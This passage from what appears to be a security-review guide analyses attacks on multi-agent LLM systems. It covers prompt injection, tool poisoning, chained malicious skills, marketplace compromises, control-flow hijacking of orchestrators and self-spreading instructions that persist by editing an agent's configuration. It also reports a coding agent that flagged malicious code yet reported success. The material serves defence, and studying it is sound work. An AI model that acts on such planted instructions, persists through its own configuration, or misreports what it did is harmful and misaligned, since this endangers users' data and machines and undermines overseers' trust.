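A cut is a set of links whose removal leaves no route from the untrusted inputs to the harm. A link counts as removed once an attacker's influence can no longer pass along it, even if the two parts of the system it joins are still connected.

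All four routes in the purchasing system use the link from the payments agent to the bank, so the smallest cut contains only that link. The company can't stop making payments, but it can have a separate payment service refuse payments to any account that isn't on an approved list. A person adds each account to the list after confirming it with the supplier, and no agent can edit the list.

The last condition is essential because, if the payment service checked account numbers against the supplier record, the mail agent could change the record and the false account would pass. The map should therefore also include the information that a safeguard relies on.

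If the company can't add a check at that point, the smallest cut contains two links. One route to the payments agent runs from email through the supplier record, and another runs from the connector through the orchestrator and manager. The routes share no links before they reach the payments agent, so blocking any single link before that point leaves at least one route open. Menger's theorem in graph theory states that the smallest number of links in a cut equals the largest number of routes that share no links.

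One cut of this size is to remove the mail agent's ability to change the supplier record and have the manager verify each payee independently of the orchestrator's request. Strengthening only the manager's check would leave both routes through the record open. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that filtering one message is not enough if another route leads to the same effect.

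The two input links, from email to the mail agent and from the connector to the research agent, also form a cut in theory. But blocking attacks there while keeping the agents useful would require a filter that recognises every malicious message or catalogue entry, and no filter can do that reliably.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, works through this difference for a larger scenario, in which many agents carry a dormant malicious rule that later activates. The attack always needs six core conditions: the rule is present, it survives, something triggers it, the agent has the authority to act, a valuable target is within reach, and containment and recovery fail. It can reach many agents in three ways:

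Harm = core AND [(compromised release AND broadcast trigger) OR (later seeding AND broadcast trigger) OR spread between agents]

Removing any one core condition prevents the harm. If all the core conditions remain, a defender must block the spread between agents, along with either the broadcast trigger or both compromised releases and later seeding. Scanning new releases alone would leave the other paths open.

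Matsuoka adds that some of these cuts are easier to enforce than others. Detecting a dormant rule requires judging what text means or where it came from, and that judgement may be wrong. A control outside the model can limit an agent's authority or protect the backups without relying on such a judgement.

A cut applies to one harm and one version of the system. The approved list of accounts would not stop a hijacked mail agent from sending confidential quotes to a competitor, so data theft needs its own trace and cut. Yang and colleagues also point out that deployed systems may create agents, change the routes messages take and delegate authority while they run. The reviewer should redraw the map when permissions or components change, and include any agents or permissions that the system can create.

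### The promptware kill chain

Reviewers can use a map to see where an attack could go, and a list of stages to consider what the attacker might gain along the way. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "promptware" for prompts that attackers design to behave like malware, and divides such attacks into seven stages.

| Stage | What happens | Where it could appear in the purchasing system |
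|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Malicious text enters a model's context through prompt injection | An email or catalogue entry |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something that its training or instructions should have made it refuse; the paper equates this with jailbreaking | The mail agent ignores a rule about changing bank details |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text makes the model find out which tools, data and agents it can reach | The research agent asks what the other agents can do |
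| Persistence | The instructions survive into later sessions, in memory or in documents the system retrieves | Malicious text stays in the mailbox or the supplier record |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions to the compromised system | The research agent keeps fetching instructions through the connector |
| Lateral movement | The compromise spreads to other agents, applications or users | The research agent influences the orchestrator |
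| Actions on objective | The attacker achieves the intended harm | The payments agent pays the wrong account |

Brodt and colleagues accept that attackers may skip the stages, merge them or carry out several at once. For example, an attacker who already knows the target does not need reconnaissance.

Command and control depends on persistence, because new instructions only help an attacker who still has a foothold when they arrive. Preventing persistence therefore prevents command and control, although an attack could still succeed within one session. Command and control also requires the system to fetch untrusted content from the internet. Persistence can work without command and control, because a malicious instruction in an agent's memory can repeat the same task indefinitely without further contact from the attacker.

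An attack demonstrated against ChatGPT in October 2024 required that a web page could cause ChatGPT to save a memory, and that ChatGPT would later fetch content from the attacker's pages. The instructions were saved from the web page into long-term memory, so the attacker could change the task and continue to steal data. Asking the user to confirm each new memory would make the attack harder, though a user might still approve a malicious one.

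A calendar attack on Google Assistant shows that an attacker can do a lot without every stage, since it involved neither reconnaissance nor command and control. A shorter article by Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), also called *The Promptware Kill Chain*, explains that the attack required an assistant that read invitations from outsiders and could open other applications. Instructions in a calendar entry made the assistant open Zoom, which secretly streamed video of the user. A suitable remedy is for the assistant to ask the user before opening an application that uses the camera.

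### The review of 36 cases

Brodt and colleagues applied the stages to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They also rated defences against each stage, and these ratings are relevant to choosing which links to cut.

| Period | Cases | With lateral movement | With four or more stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| 2025–2026 | 21 | 8 | 15 |

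No case covered all seven stages, and none had more than five. Only two included command and control through prompts.

The paper gives inconsistent totals for cases with four or more stages. The abstract gives "at least" 21 and the introduction "at least" 15, but the summary table lists 13 cases with four stages and nine with five, for a total of 22. Counting the stages case by case also gives 22, so this is probably the right figure. The introduction's 15 matches the number for 2025–2026 alone, so it may exclude the earlier cases.

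The totals also depend on what counts as a stage. Brodt and colleagues count a malicious email as persistent if it stays in a mailbox from which an assistant may later retrieve it. By this rule, the EchoLeak attack had persistence, although it did not need to change the assistant's memory. Excluding this kind of persistence would reduce the number of cases with four or more stages from 22 to 17.

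The term "lateral movement" is similarly broad. In four of the eleven cases, it meant abusing permissions that an application already had, as when Google Assistant opened Zoom. Brodt and colleagues label only one case, a 2024 demonstration called Prompt Infection, as movement between agents. The review is therefore weaker evidence that attacks between agents have become common than that attacks on connected applications have become more elaborate.

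Even the broader trend is uncertain. Lateral movement rose from 25% of cases in 2024 to 38% in 2025–2026, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. The paper's list is also a selection of prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by security researchers, who have reason to publish attacks that are new or unusually elaborate. The figure of 8 in 21 describes the published cases on the list and is not an estimate of how often attackers move between systems, since nobody has counted the simpler attacks or the failed attempts.

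### Branches and loops

A sequence of stages describes a branching system poorly. In the purchasing example, the email and connector routes through the manager could have the same stages. A reviewer who looked only at the stages might block the email route without noticing that the connector route still led to the bank.

Brodt and colleagues anticipate some of this criticism by calling the kill chain "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". Reviewers may still treat it as a required sequence. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, distinguishes getting a model past its safety training from getting an agent to misuse permissions it already has. The privilege escalation stage can blur the two. EchoLeak relied mainly on existing permissions. A confused deputy attack may likewise need no jailbreak, so a reviewer who expected one would miss a workable path.

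Yang and colleagues' model suits branching paths better. They record where the attacker starts, which connections the attacker's influence crosses and what harm follows, and they allow one path to combine several patterns of attack. However, they found uneven evidence for these patterns, with many studies of malicious content spreading between agents but few of agents gradually steering one another towards a different goal.

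Loops are harder still to represent as a sequence. Matsuoka gives an example with two groups of agents, using invented numbers. Each compromised agent in a networked group compromises, on average, 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in a more isolated group. Each compromised agent in the isolated group compromises 0.45 others in its own group and 0.55 in the networked one. In a table with the source group in the rows, this is:

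B = [0.75 0.40; 0.55 0.45]

The compromise would die out within either group alone, because each agent compromises fewer than one other, but the two groups keep reinfecting each other. The long-run growth per round is the largest eigenvalue of B, about 1.09, so the compromise is expected to spread. When both within-group numbers are below one, this happens if the product of the two cross-group numbers exceeds the product of the within-group shortfalls from one. Here 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, which is more than 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375. Reducing traffic in one direction between the groups could be enough to make the compromise die out.

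Evidence for every link in a path doesn't show that anyone has completed the whole path. Matsuoka found published support for each link in the dormant-rule scenario, but no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of an attack that combined them all. Yang and colleagues add that even a completed attack may not show that the connection between agents mattered. A tester can check by repeating the attack without the connection. If the same harm occurs just as often, the weakness probably lies in a single agent, and cutting the connection would not fix it.

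## Checking third-party tools, skills and agents

In the purchasing system, two of the four routes to the bank start at the catalogue connector, which another firm owns and can change. An attack through a component like this usually requires that someone adopts the component, its content reaches an agent, the agent acts on that content, and the agent has access that the attacker can use.

A reviewer can check adoption, reach and access from records and configuration files. Whether an agent acts on what it reads depends mainly on the model, and most published tests measure this. Ordinary malicious code can work even if the agent doesn't act on what it reads, because the code runs regardless of the model's output.

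### Malicious, compromised and changed components

Some components are malicious from the start. An attacker might publish a purchase-order skill that does its advertised job and also contains harmful instructions. Other components have honest authors, but an attacker tampers with a copy or steals the account used to publish them.

A component can also become harmful after a company approves it. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) notes that an MCP server's owner can change a tool's definition after a user has approved it. The client, the software that connects an agent to the server, has no built-in way to detect the change. Security researchers call this a "rug pull" when the owner first wins trust and then swaps the definition.

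The right check depends on who made the tool, skill or agent malicious, and when. A careful review before adoption might catch a malicious skill, but not a change made a month later. Comparing a download with the author's original can reveal tampering by someone else, but it doesn't help if the author is the attacker.

Counts of vulnerable components are easier to find than counts of malicious ones. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, cites one study that found 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057 registry entries and another that found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers. A vulnerable server may have an honest owner, so neither figure estimates how many servers are malicious.

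### Why a description can do harm without any code

A model uses the tool descriptions supplied by a connector's owner to choose a tool and fill in its inputs, so it treats them as guidance. Tool poisoning means hiding malicious instructions in those descriptions.

A poisoned tool can do harm without being run, because the agent reads its description. If the research agent can also read company files, instructions that the catalogue connector's owner puts in the description could lead the agent to misuse its file-reading tool and leak confidential files. The attack requires an agent that has both the connector and the file-reading tool, and a model that follows the description. A log of tool calls would show only the familiar file-reading tool. The remedies are to review descriptions as if they were instructions, and to keep sensitive files away from agents that read descriptions written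 by outsiders.

Skill files are harder to defend against than tool descriptions. A designer can tell a model to treat a tool description as reference material, but a skill is useful only if the agent follows its instructions. A reviewer therefore has to decide whether those instructions are acceptable. This requires understanding what they mean, so a search for malicious code isn't enough.

### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

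*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the first benchmark of tool poisoning on real servers. It uses 45 working MCP servers with 353 genuine tools and has 1,348 test cases, each of which pairs an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool. The model sees the poisoned tool alongside the server's genuine ones. An attack succeeds if the model chooses a genuine tool to carry out the malicious action.

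Attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings. They succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%, and every model explicitly refused in fewer than 3% of cases. The most successful type of attack, at 46.7% on average, kept the requested action but changed a detail, such as the recipient of an email. This is a reason for a payment system to check the account number as well as the type of action.

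MCPTox measures which actions a model selects, so it doesn't show that those actions would have caused harm. It may also understate the attacker's influence, because in 18.9% of the failed attacks the model called the poisoned tool directly. The researchers counted these attacks as failures because the calls would be easier to notice.

A newer test checked whether the actions agents chose actually took place. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports 45 attack scenarios run on 18 models in July 2026, using 11 agent frameworks and OpenAI's plain API. The researchers gave each agent working tools, planted a fake secret among its files and recorded any traffic to the attacker's address. Attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time overall, ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro.

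The secret reached the attacker's address in 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks, or about 3% of all completed tests. This probably underestimates the harm, because in about half of the successful attacks the agent called a dummy tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call but sent nothing on. A real attacker would have received whatever the call contained.

The framework mattered much less than the model. Nine of the 12 configurations had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none of the 12 inspected the content of tool descriptions. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it rejects tools with duplicate names. AG2's was 4.6%, mainly because it rarely completed the outgoing call, and Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating it as a hardened framework.

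The two tests differ on how a model's capability affects the risk. In MCPTox, turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate against the smallest Qwen3 model from 14.0% to 41.8%. MCPTox concludes that more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. In the 2026 test, however, attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against three newer Anthropic models, compared with 12.5% and 14.5% for two older ones. Among Mistral's models, the newest and largest did worst. How a developer trains a model to handle such attacks probably matters more than the model's general ability.

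Published attack success rates are a poor substitute for testing the system under review. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox and 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's later test. The two tests used different requests, harmful actions and definitions of success. Shaikh and Montaruli also didn't measure how well each model used tools without an attack, so a low rate could partly reflect a model that seldom completes tool calls. Their scenarios came from published techniques, which may have been in newer models' training data.

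### Skills that do harm in sequence

An agent may use several skills for one task, and the files it writes while following one skill can guide it when it follows the next. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether malicious skills could exploit this. The attack works only if the agent loads several of the attacker's skills and then accepts a file it wrote earlier as proof that the user approved an action. The attacker's claim of approval starts in a downloaded skill and ends up in a file that looks like the agent's own record of its work.

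The study tested Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Kimi K2.6. The attacks aimed to make an agent send material outside the task, run an outside script, delete a file or write content that contradicted its source. The agent took the intended action in 512 of 690 attempts (74.2%). Grok 4.5 had the lowest rate, 59.1%, and GPT-5.4 the highest, 84.3%.

The agents often completed the user's work as well. On GPT-5.4, the share of task checks passed changed by an average of only 2.6 percentage points, so someone who looked just at the finished work might not notice the attack. A separate set of attacks was designed to waste resources by making agents repeat work. These raised average token use per task by a factor of 2.2 to 36.4, depending on the model.

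Dong and colleagues compared the full sequence of skills with three other versions on two of the models:

| Version | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full sequence of skills | 84.3% | 75.7% |
| Full sequence, but the record denies approval | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| All instructions merged into one skill | 17.4% | 10.4% |
| Unwanted action stated directly in one skill | 3.5% | 3.5% |

A reviewer who searches each skill for an openly harmful request is therefore looking for the version that worked least often. Splitting the instructions may not explain the whole difference, because merging them also changed how the agent stored information between steps.

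The 74.2% rate was also measured with the malicious skills already available to the agent. The researchers wrote these skills for particular tasks and refined them in trial runs, so a malicious skill picked at random from a marketplace would probably succeed less often. Even so, the results are a reason not to rely on a model's score in a different test. The attacks succeeded in 72.2% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 5, compared with only 1.9% in the tool-poisoning test.

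The tested defence marked as untrusted every file that the agent created or changed while using a skill, then asked the model to check the contents against the user's original request. On GPT-5.4, this reduced the attack success rate from 84.3% to 59.1%. It also reduced the share of checks passed on 72 harmless tasks from 86.7% to 56.3%, a large loss for a defence that stopped fewer than a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Dong and colleagues did not test attackers who adapted to the defence. The model still made the final decision, with no independent permission check in front of the tools.

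A short proof in the same paper explains why a progress record cannot settle whether an action is allowed. Suppose an agent decides using only what it can see when it reads the record. Let FA be the probability that it allows a prohibited action, and FD the probability that it refuses a permitted one. Then:

FA + FD ≥ 1 − TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how different the available information looks in permitted and prohibited cases. It is 0 if the cases look identical and 1 if the agent can always tell them apart. When TV is 0, an agent that never allows a prohibited action must also refuse every permitted one. Copying the record or confirming that nobody has altered it doesn't help the agent tell the cases apart, but consulting the original request can.

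### Incidents and demonstrations in 2026

On 29 October 2026, an attacker put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace for the code editor Cursor. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the copy was available for about eleven hours and affected at most 5,000 users. The extension tried to give the attacker remote login access to users' machines. This failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights, but the extension still installed persistent scripts and sent the attacker details about the machine.

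Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key Cursor had issued to another company, Fireworks. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, quotes Cursor's explanation that the attacker then used a credential from its exposed internal data to place the tampered copies directly on the marketplace's cache. The code reached developers' machines when they installed or updated the extension, so the attack did not depend on a model following an instruction. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, notes that extensions run with the user's own permissions, which gave the code immediate access to local files.

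Criminals have also abused trusted publishing accounts as part of a wider campaign. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) summarises Google's findings on a group it tracks as UNC6780. The group stole tokens from build machines and used them to publish compromised packages that passed automated trust checks. It also planted or altered files in the hidden project folders that coding assistants use. Google says this helped the malware blend in, so the case is firm evidence of tampering but weaker evidence that the assistants followed the attackers' instructions.

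Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, describes an attempted attack in which a customer's coding agent followed a planted instruction file in the Downloads folder and tried to install a known malicious package. The firm's product blocked the installation before any code ran. The agent had automatically loaded the file from the folder where it was working, without anyone choosing to adopt it.

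The firm then showed in its laboratory that a website could place such a file without the user's approval, and that both OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code would act on it. The customer's file may have arrived the same way, but nobody knew how it got there. The account comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks. In any case, it is sensible and easy to keep agents out of folders that websites can write to and to require approval before an agent loads a new instruction file.

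TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found references to unclaimed components that did not yet exist in guidance files for language models on 120 web domains. An attacker who claimed one could supply malicious code to an agent that installs whatever the guidance recommends, moving the attack from a public website to the machine where the agent runs. A list of approved sources that the agent can't change would block this attack.

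### Seven checks and their limits

The order of the checks matters because a company can't verify the source of a component it doesn't know it has, or detect a change without a record of what it approved.

| Check | What it can prove | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which known components the system loads, and which agents read them | Components that agents load or install for themselves; whether a component is harmful |
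| Source | Who publishes the component and where the company obtained it | An unreliable publisher, or one who has lost control of an account |
| Fixed version | The system uses the same files that someone reviewed | Harm in the reviewed files; code on the owner's server |
| Signature | The files are intact and came from the holder of a particular key | Bad intent; a stolen key |
| Change alert | A definition differs from the approved copy | Harm in the approved copy; changes in a tool's results |
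| Isolated trial | How the component behaved under the tested conditions | Behaviour that depends on another component, task or date |
| Removal | The system no longer loads the component | Scripts, files or stolen credentials that remain |

The inventory should include every folder from which an agent loads instructions and the components that someone chose to install. It should also record the status of the accounts that components use, which was decisive in the ADK repository. Outside agents need entries too, even though their owners may not reveal their models or instructions.

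Checking the source is mostly the operator's job. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five security reports to four organisations about how their software handles MCP tools, and all five were rejected. LangChain replied that its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft replied that the documentation for AutoGen, its agent framework, describes MCP servers as trusted, so an attacker would already have to control one. That position is coherent for a framework, but it means whoever connects the servers must decide which to trust.

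To fix a version, the company should record a hash of the files as well as the version number. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and it should change if the file does. The tampered Claude Code extension was labelled 2.1.313, so a rule that checked only the number would have accepted it wherever that version was approved. Fixing versions also delays security updates, so someone has to review and approve new releases promptly.

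When a connector runs on its owner's server, the company can hash the tool descriptions but can't stop the owner from changing the code behind them. An outside agent's owner may likewise change its model or instructions without changing its published description.

A publisher signs a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A client that required Anthropic's own signature would probably have rejected the copies on Cursor's cache, unless the attacker also had Anthropic's private key. A signature from the marketplace might have offered less protection, since the attacker had already reached the marketplace's systems. Checks on origin don't catch malicious releases that come from the expected account, as UNC6780's packages did. They also don't catch a skill that its author wrote to cause harm and then signed.

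To raise change alerts, the client needs to compare each tool's definition with the approved copy every time an agent connects. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of internet-facing MCP servers, requested each server's tool list twice in one session, either 30 seconds apart or before and after calling a tool. This can catch a substitution made during the session but would miss one that the server's owner makes a week later. When a definition changes, the client should stop using the tool until someone has read the new text. Harmless wording corrections will also trigger alerts, and reviewers who see many of these may start approving changes without reading them.

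An automatic scan can help reviewers decide which descriptions to read first. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for instruction-like wording, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, usually because the description mentioned another tool for a legitimate reason. If one description in 100 were malicious and these rates held, only about 6% of those flagged would be malicious, and the scan would miss more than half of the malicious descriptions.

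In an isolated trial, testers run the component on a separate machine with fake credentials and record its files, tool calls and network traffic. They should use the same model as the live system, because attack success rates vary widely between models. They should also compare the agent's actions with what the user asked for, because an agent can cause harm while completing the task.

Testing each component alone can miss attacks that depend on a combination of components. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that harm can depend on two parts that each look harmless, one in a user's request and the other in an outside agent's hidden instructions. A system with 20 components has 190 pairs, which may be too many to test. The map of the system can narrow these to pairs whose components share an agent or a data store, or can pass content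 to each other.

Removing a malicious component should include cleaning up whatever it left behind. Cursor warned that the extension's scripts could keep running after it was uninstalled, and told affected users to replace any credentials the machine could access. They had to do this from a different, trusted machine, because an attacker who still had access could steal the new credentials too. After removing a malicious skill, a company should also check the memories and files that agents wrote while following it. Otherwise, another agent may later read the attacker's claims and treat them as the company's own records.

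## Checking what agents accept from one another

An agent built entirely from approved components can still pass on an attacker's text. Suppose the mail agent in the purchasing system receives a request, apparently from the orchestrator, to change a supplier's bank details. An outsider may have forged the request. The orchestrator may have sent it while pursuing a goal that an attacker gave it. Or the orchestrator, working normally, may have passed on a false notice that the research agent found in the product catalogue.

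The mail agent would see much the same text in each case, but the cases need different checks.

| Failure | What it requires | Does authentication catch it? | Check that addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged or altered message | Access to the channel or a false membership, and a receiver that doesn't verify senders | Yes | Proof of who sent the message and that nobody changed it |
| Genuine message from a compromised agent | Influence over what a legitimate agent is trying to do | No, because the agent can sign its own messages | Limits on what that agent may request, enforced outside the model |
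| Hostile content relayed by an honest agent | A source the agent reads, and a receiver that acts on the content | No, because the sender is who it claims to be | A record of where the content came from, and rules on what such content may trigger |

A compromised agent can look the same in a log as an uncompromised agent that relays a bad catalogue entry. A team can repair the first by resetting it and clearing its memory, but resetting the second achieves little because it will read the same entry again the next day.

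Chu gives a formal argument that a control at one layer of an agent system can't detect an attack confined to another layer. Signatures protect only the channel, so they help only with the case in the first row of the table.

### Forged and intercepted messages

An attacker who wants to read or alter messages must get between the agents, for example by controlling a message server, or add a fake agent that the others accept. Encrypted connections that require both ends to prove their identity keep outsiders off the channel. If an attacker could compromise a server that carries the messages, the sender should also sign each one so that the receiver can detect changes. The signature should cover the recipient, the task and the time as well as the text. Otherwise an attacker could copy a genuine request and send it again.

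An attacker may also target an orchestrator's choice of agent. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) cites earlier tests in which spoofed agent cards redirected that choice. Even a signed card can contain false claims.

### How a status report can steer an orchestrator

Agents send one another results and status reports, such as error messages and progress notes. The attack that Triedman and colleagues tested on three frameworks exploited these reports. The malicious pages and files resembled an error report, so the orchestrator called the code-running agent to resolve the apparent error. This is control-flow hijacking, in which the attacker changes which agents act and in what order. Each agent may still be trying to finish the user's task.

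The tests covered the frameworks AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with models from 2024. The table shows how often a malicious web page led each system to run the attacker's code.

| Framework | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, simpler orchestrator | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, fixed rotation | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
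| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The published averages for these five rows are 45–64%, but averaging the individual rates gives about 49–77%, so the published figures may be too low.

When a user in the same study asked for the harmful action directly, GPT-4o never carried it out, GPT-4o mini did so 6% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 37% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 41%. Yet systems running on GPT-4o ran the attacker's code in 58–90% of attempts. A model's refusal of a harmful request is therefore poor evidence that a system built on it will refuse too. When asked for harmless files and pages in the same wording, the systems retrieved them 86–100% of the time, so some configurations completed the attack about as reliably as an ordinary task.

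In AutoGen's fixed rotation, no orchestrator chooses which agent goes next. The attack still worked in 60–100% of attempts, presumably because the agent that ran code was part of the rotation and could read what the others had written. A fixed order helps only if it leaves out agents the task doesn't need.

In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator. The warning beside the code did not stop the orchestrator from then telling the agent to run it.

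The security firm Trail of Bits reproduced the attack on Google's ADK in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), so the weakness was not limited to the three original frameworks. The firm published no success rates, so its demonstrations don't show how often the attack works on ADK.

In another of the firm's demonstrations, an agent saved an instruction from a web page as a user preference, which redirected a later task involving a different page. The attack needed an agent that could write page content to its memory without a check. Trail of Bits recommends limiting such preferences to a few fixed values, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit in a weather system.

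Triedman and colleagues consider control-flow hijacking distinct from indirect prompt injection, partly because three older styles of injection almost never worked in their tests, while Trail of Bits describes it as a variant. The failure of the older injections is weak evidence of a separate mechanism, since those attacks targeted individual agents. Under either classification, a reviewer who tests each agent alone can miss an attack on the orchestrator.

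### Do agents trust one another too much?

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) reports that 41.2%, 52.9% or 82.4% of models ran malware at least once, depending on how the malicious request arrived. These percentages are shares of models, not attack success rates. A later version of the study added tests and reported higher shares.

| Source of the request | Original version, 17 models | Revised version, 18 models |
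|---|---|---|
| A direct prompt | 7 models (41.2%) | 17 models (94.4%) |
| A retrieved document | 9 models (52.9%) | 15 models (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 14 models (82.4%) | 18 models (100%) |

The attack required an agent that could run commands on its machine. In the test between agents, the attacker altered a document to include a request. One agent read the document and passed the request in a message to a second agent, which had access to the machine. The attacker then gained remote control of the machine.

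Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply looser rules to other agents than to people or documents. The original results support this only weakly. Seven models resisted the request when it came from a document but followed it when it came from an agent, while two did the reverse, and that split could be due to chance. The comparison may also not isolate the effect of trust, because the first agent could have reworded the request in a way that made it look less suspicious.

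The revised version's results are even harder to read as a ranking. The researchers tried six versions of the malicious request on each model and counted the model as vulnerable if any of them succeeded. With that many chances, nearly every model failed every test, and documents became the least successful route. The study is good evidence that models available in 2025 would sometimes carry out a harmful request from another agent, but much weaker evidence about how often they would or how much the sender's identity mattered.

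The revised version also tested narrower tools on three models. When the tool could perform only a simple network check, none of the called agents ran the malware, because they passed on only the address that the tool needed. This restriction didn't stop the attacks that arrived directly or in a document. When the tool gave access to a program that could start other programs, the attack between agents succeeded on all three models.

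*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) reports that models relied too heavily on other agents' opinions, even when these were wrong or contradicted information the model already had. The models also made little use of an agent's past record when deciding whether to accept its claims.

### Evidence from current models

Mao and colleagues tested how orchestrators handle conflicting advice, using models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Their benchmark, TrustFork, gives an orchestrator four subagents it can assign work to. One subagent pursues a risky goal and the other three serve the user. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so every change has to go through a subagent it has authorised.

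In runs where another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrators still adopted the risky advice, or let the subagent that gave it act, in 72.0% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 48.0% to 100% across 16 combinations of orchestrator and harness, the software that runs a model and connects it to tools. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 48.6% in one harness and 55.4% in another.

The 72.0% figure does not measure harm. Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate, 100%, but one of the lowest scores for harm at the end of the task. The figure also covers a small part of the data, since Mao and colleagues list 760 runs, out of 27,826, in which the risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. A language model judged the runs, and on a sample of 96 its judgements of this outcome matched experts' judgements fairly well (Cohen's kappa was 0.72, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect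 agreement).

No subagent contradicted another in 73.2% of tasks when the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult, and in 48.8% when it had to consult all four. Consulting all four reduced the adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the share of tasks in which the risk spread further fell by only five percentage points. When one response recommended a dangerous action, a safer one was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

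Corrections worked better when the orchestrator acted on them early and when they came from a different model family. When all four subagents responded and contradicting evidence arrived, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator changed course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. Orchestrators still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks when the correction came from a model in the same family as the risky subagent or orchestrator, compared with 3.3% when it came from another family.

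Orchestrators also relied on labels showing which subagents belonged to their own model family. They obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels were true and in 74.6% when they were false. In the examples the paper prints, the models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

With MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator, verifying subagents' identities to prove that their labels were true raised the final harm score from 17.6 to 24.1 in the OpenCode harness, from 20.6 to 23.4 in Pi, and from 16.7 to 16.9 in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues suggest that verification made the labels more credible. A risky subagent still has a risky goal after its identity is verified, just as a genuine message can come from a compromised agent. The result covers only one orchestrator model, though, and the change in OpenClaw is negligible.

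Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, but final harm rose slightly in two of the three harnesses. Requiring a check before any action had little effect on final harm and increased the average time per task in OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

### How instructions spread between agents

An instruction spreads when an agent that follows it also passes it on to others. Triedman and colleagues summarise two demonstrations from 2024. Morris II spread from one user's mailbox to another's in a simulated company email system, where each assistant drew on past messages when writing new ones. It extracted confidential data, and its results depended on the model and on how the assistants retrieved old email. Its developers also built a filter that looked for generated emails that closely resembled the earlier thread. Prompt Infection spread between the agents of a single system and led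 to harmful actions more than 80% of the time with GPT-4o.

A 2026 demonstration used software that people actually run. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw, the platform that the unauthorised Cline release installed, on an isolated network. OpenClaw has more than 40,000 active installations. The attack needed four conditions:

- The agent acts on messages or skills that come from other agents.
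- It can edit the configuration that governs its own behaviour.
- The platform reloads that configuration in every session without checking who changed it.
- The agent can post where other agents will read.

The attacker's instructions moved from a shared channel into the agent's most trusted instructions, then survived restarts and reached new agents without further help. Making the configuration read-only for the agent would stop them from persisting. The platform's existing sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the machine, stopped the attack completely in the tests. None of the public configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined had the necessary controls switched on.

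The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, and in 82% of the trials that used a malicious skill. It passed through chains of up to five agents. Chains often broke down because models reworded the instructions as they copied them. A version adapted for Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework, had similar success.

A rate of 63% could be enough for an outbreak. If each compromised agent met two new agents before anyone repaired it, it would compromise 1.26 of them on average, so the number of compromised agents would grow. A real outbreak might grow more slowly, because the 63% combines several routes under default settings and later copies can degrade. Researchers have few other results to compare this rate with. In a survey of work up to April 2026, Chu found no benchmark that tests attacks lasting from one session to the next.

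### Recording origins and restricting formats

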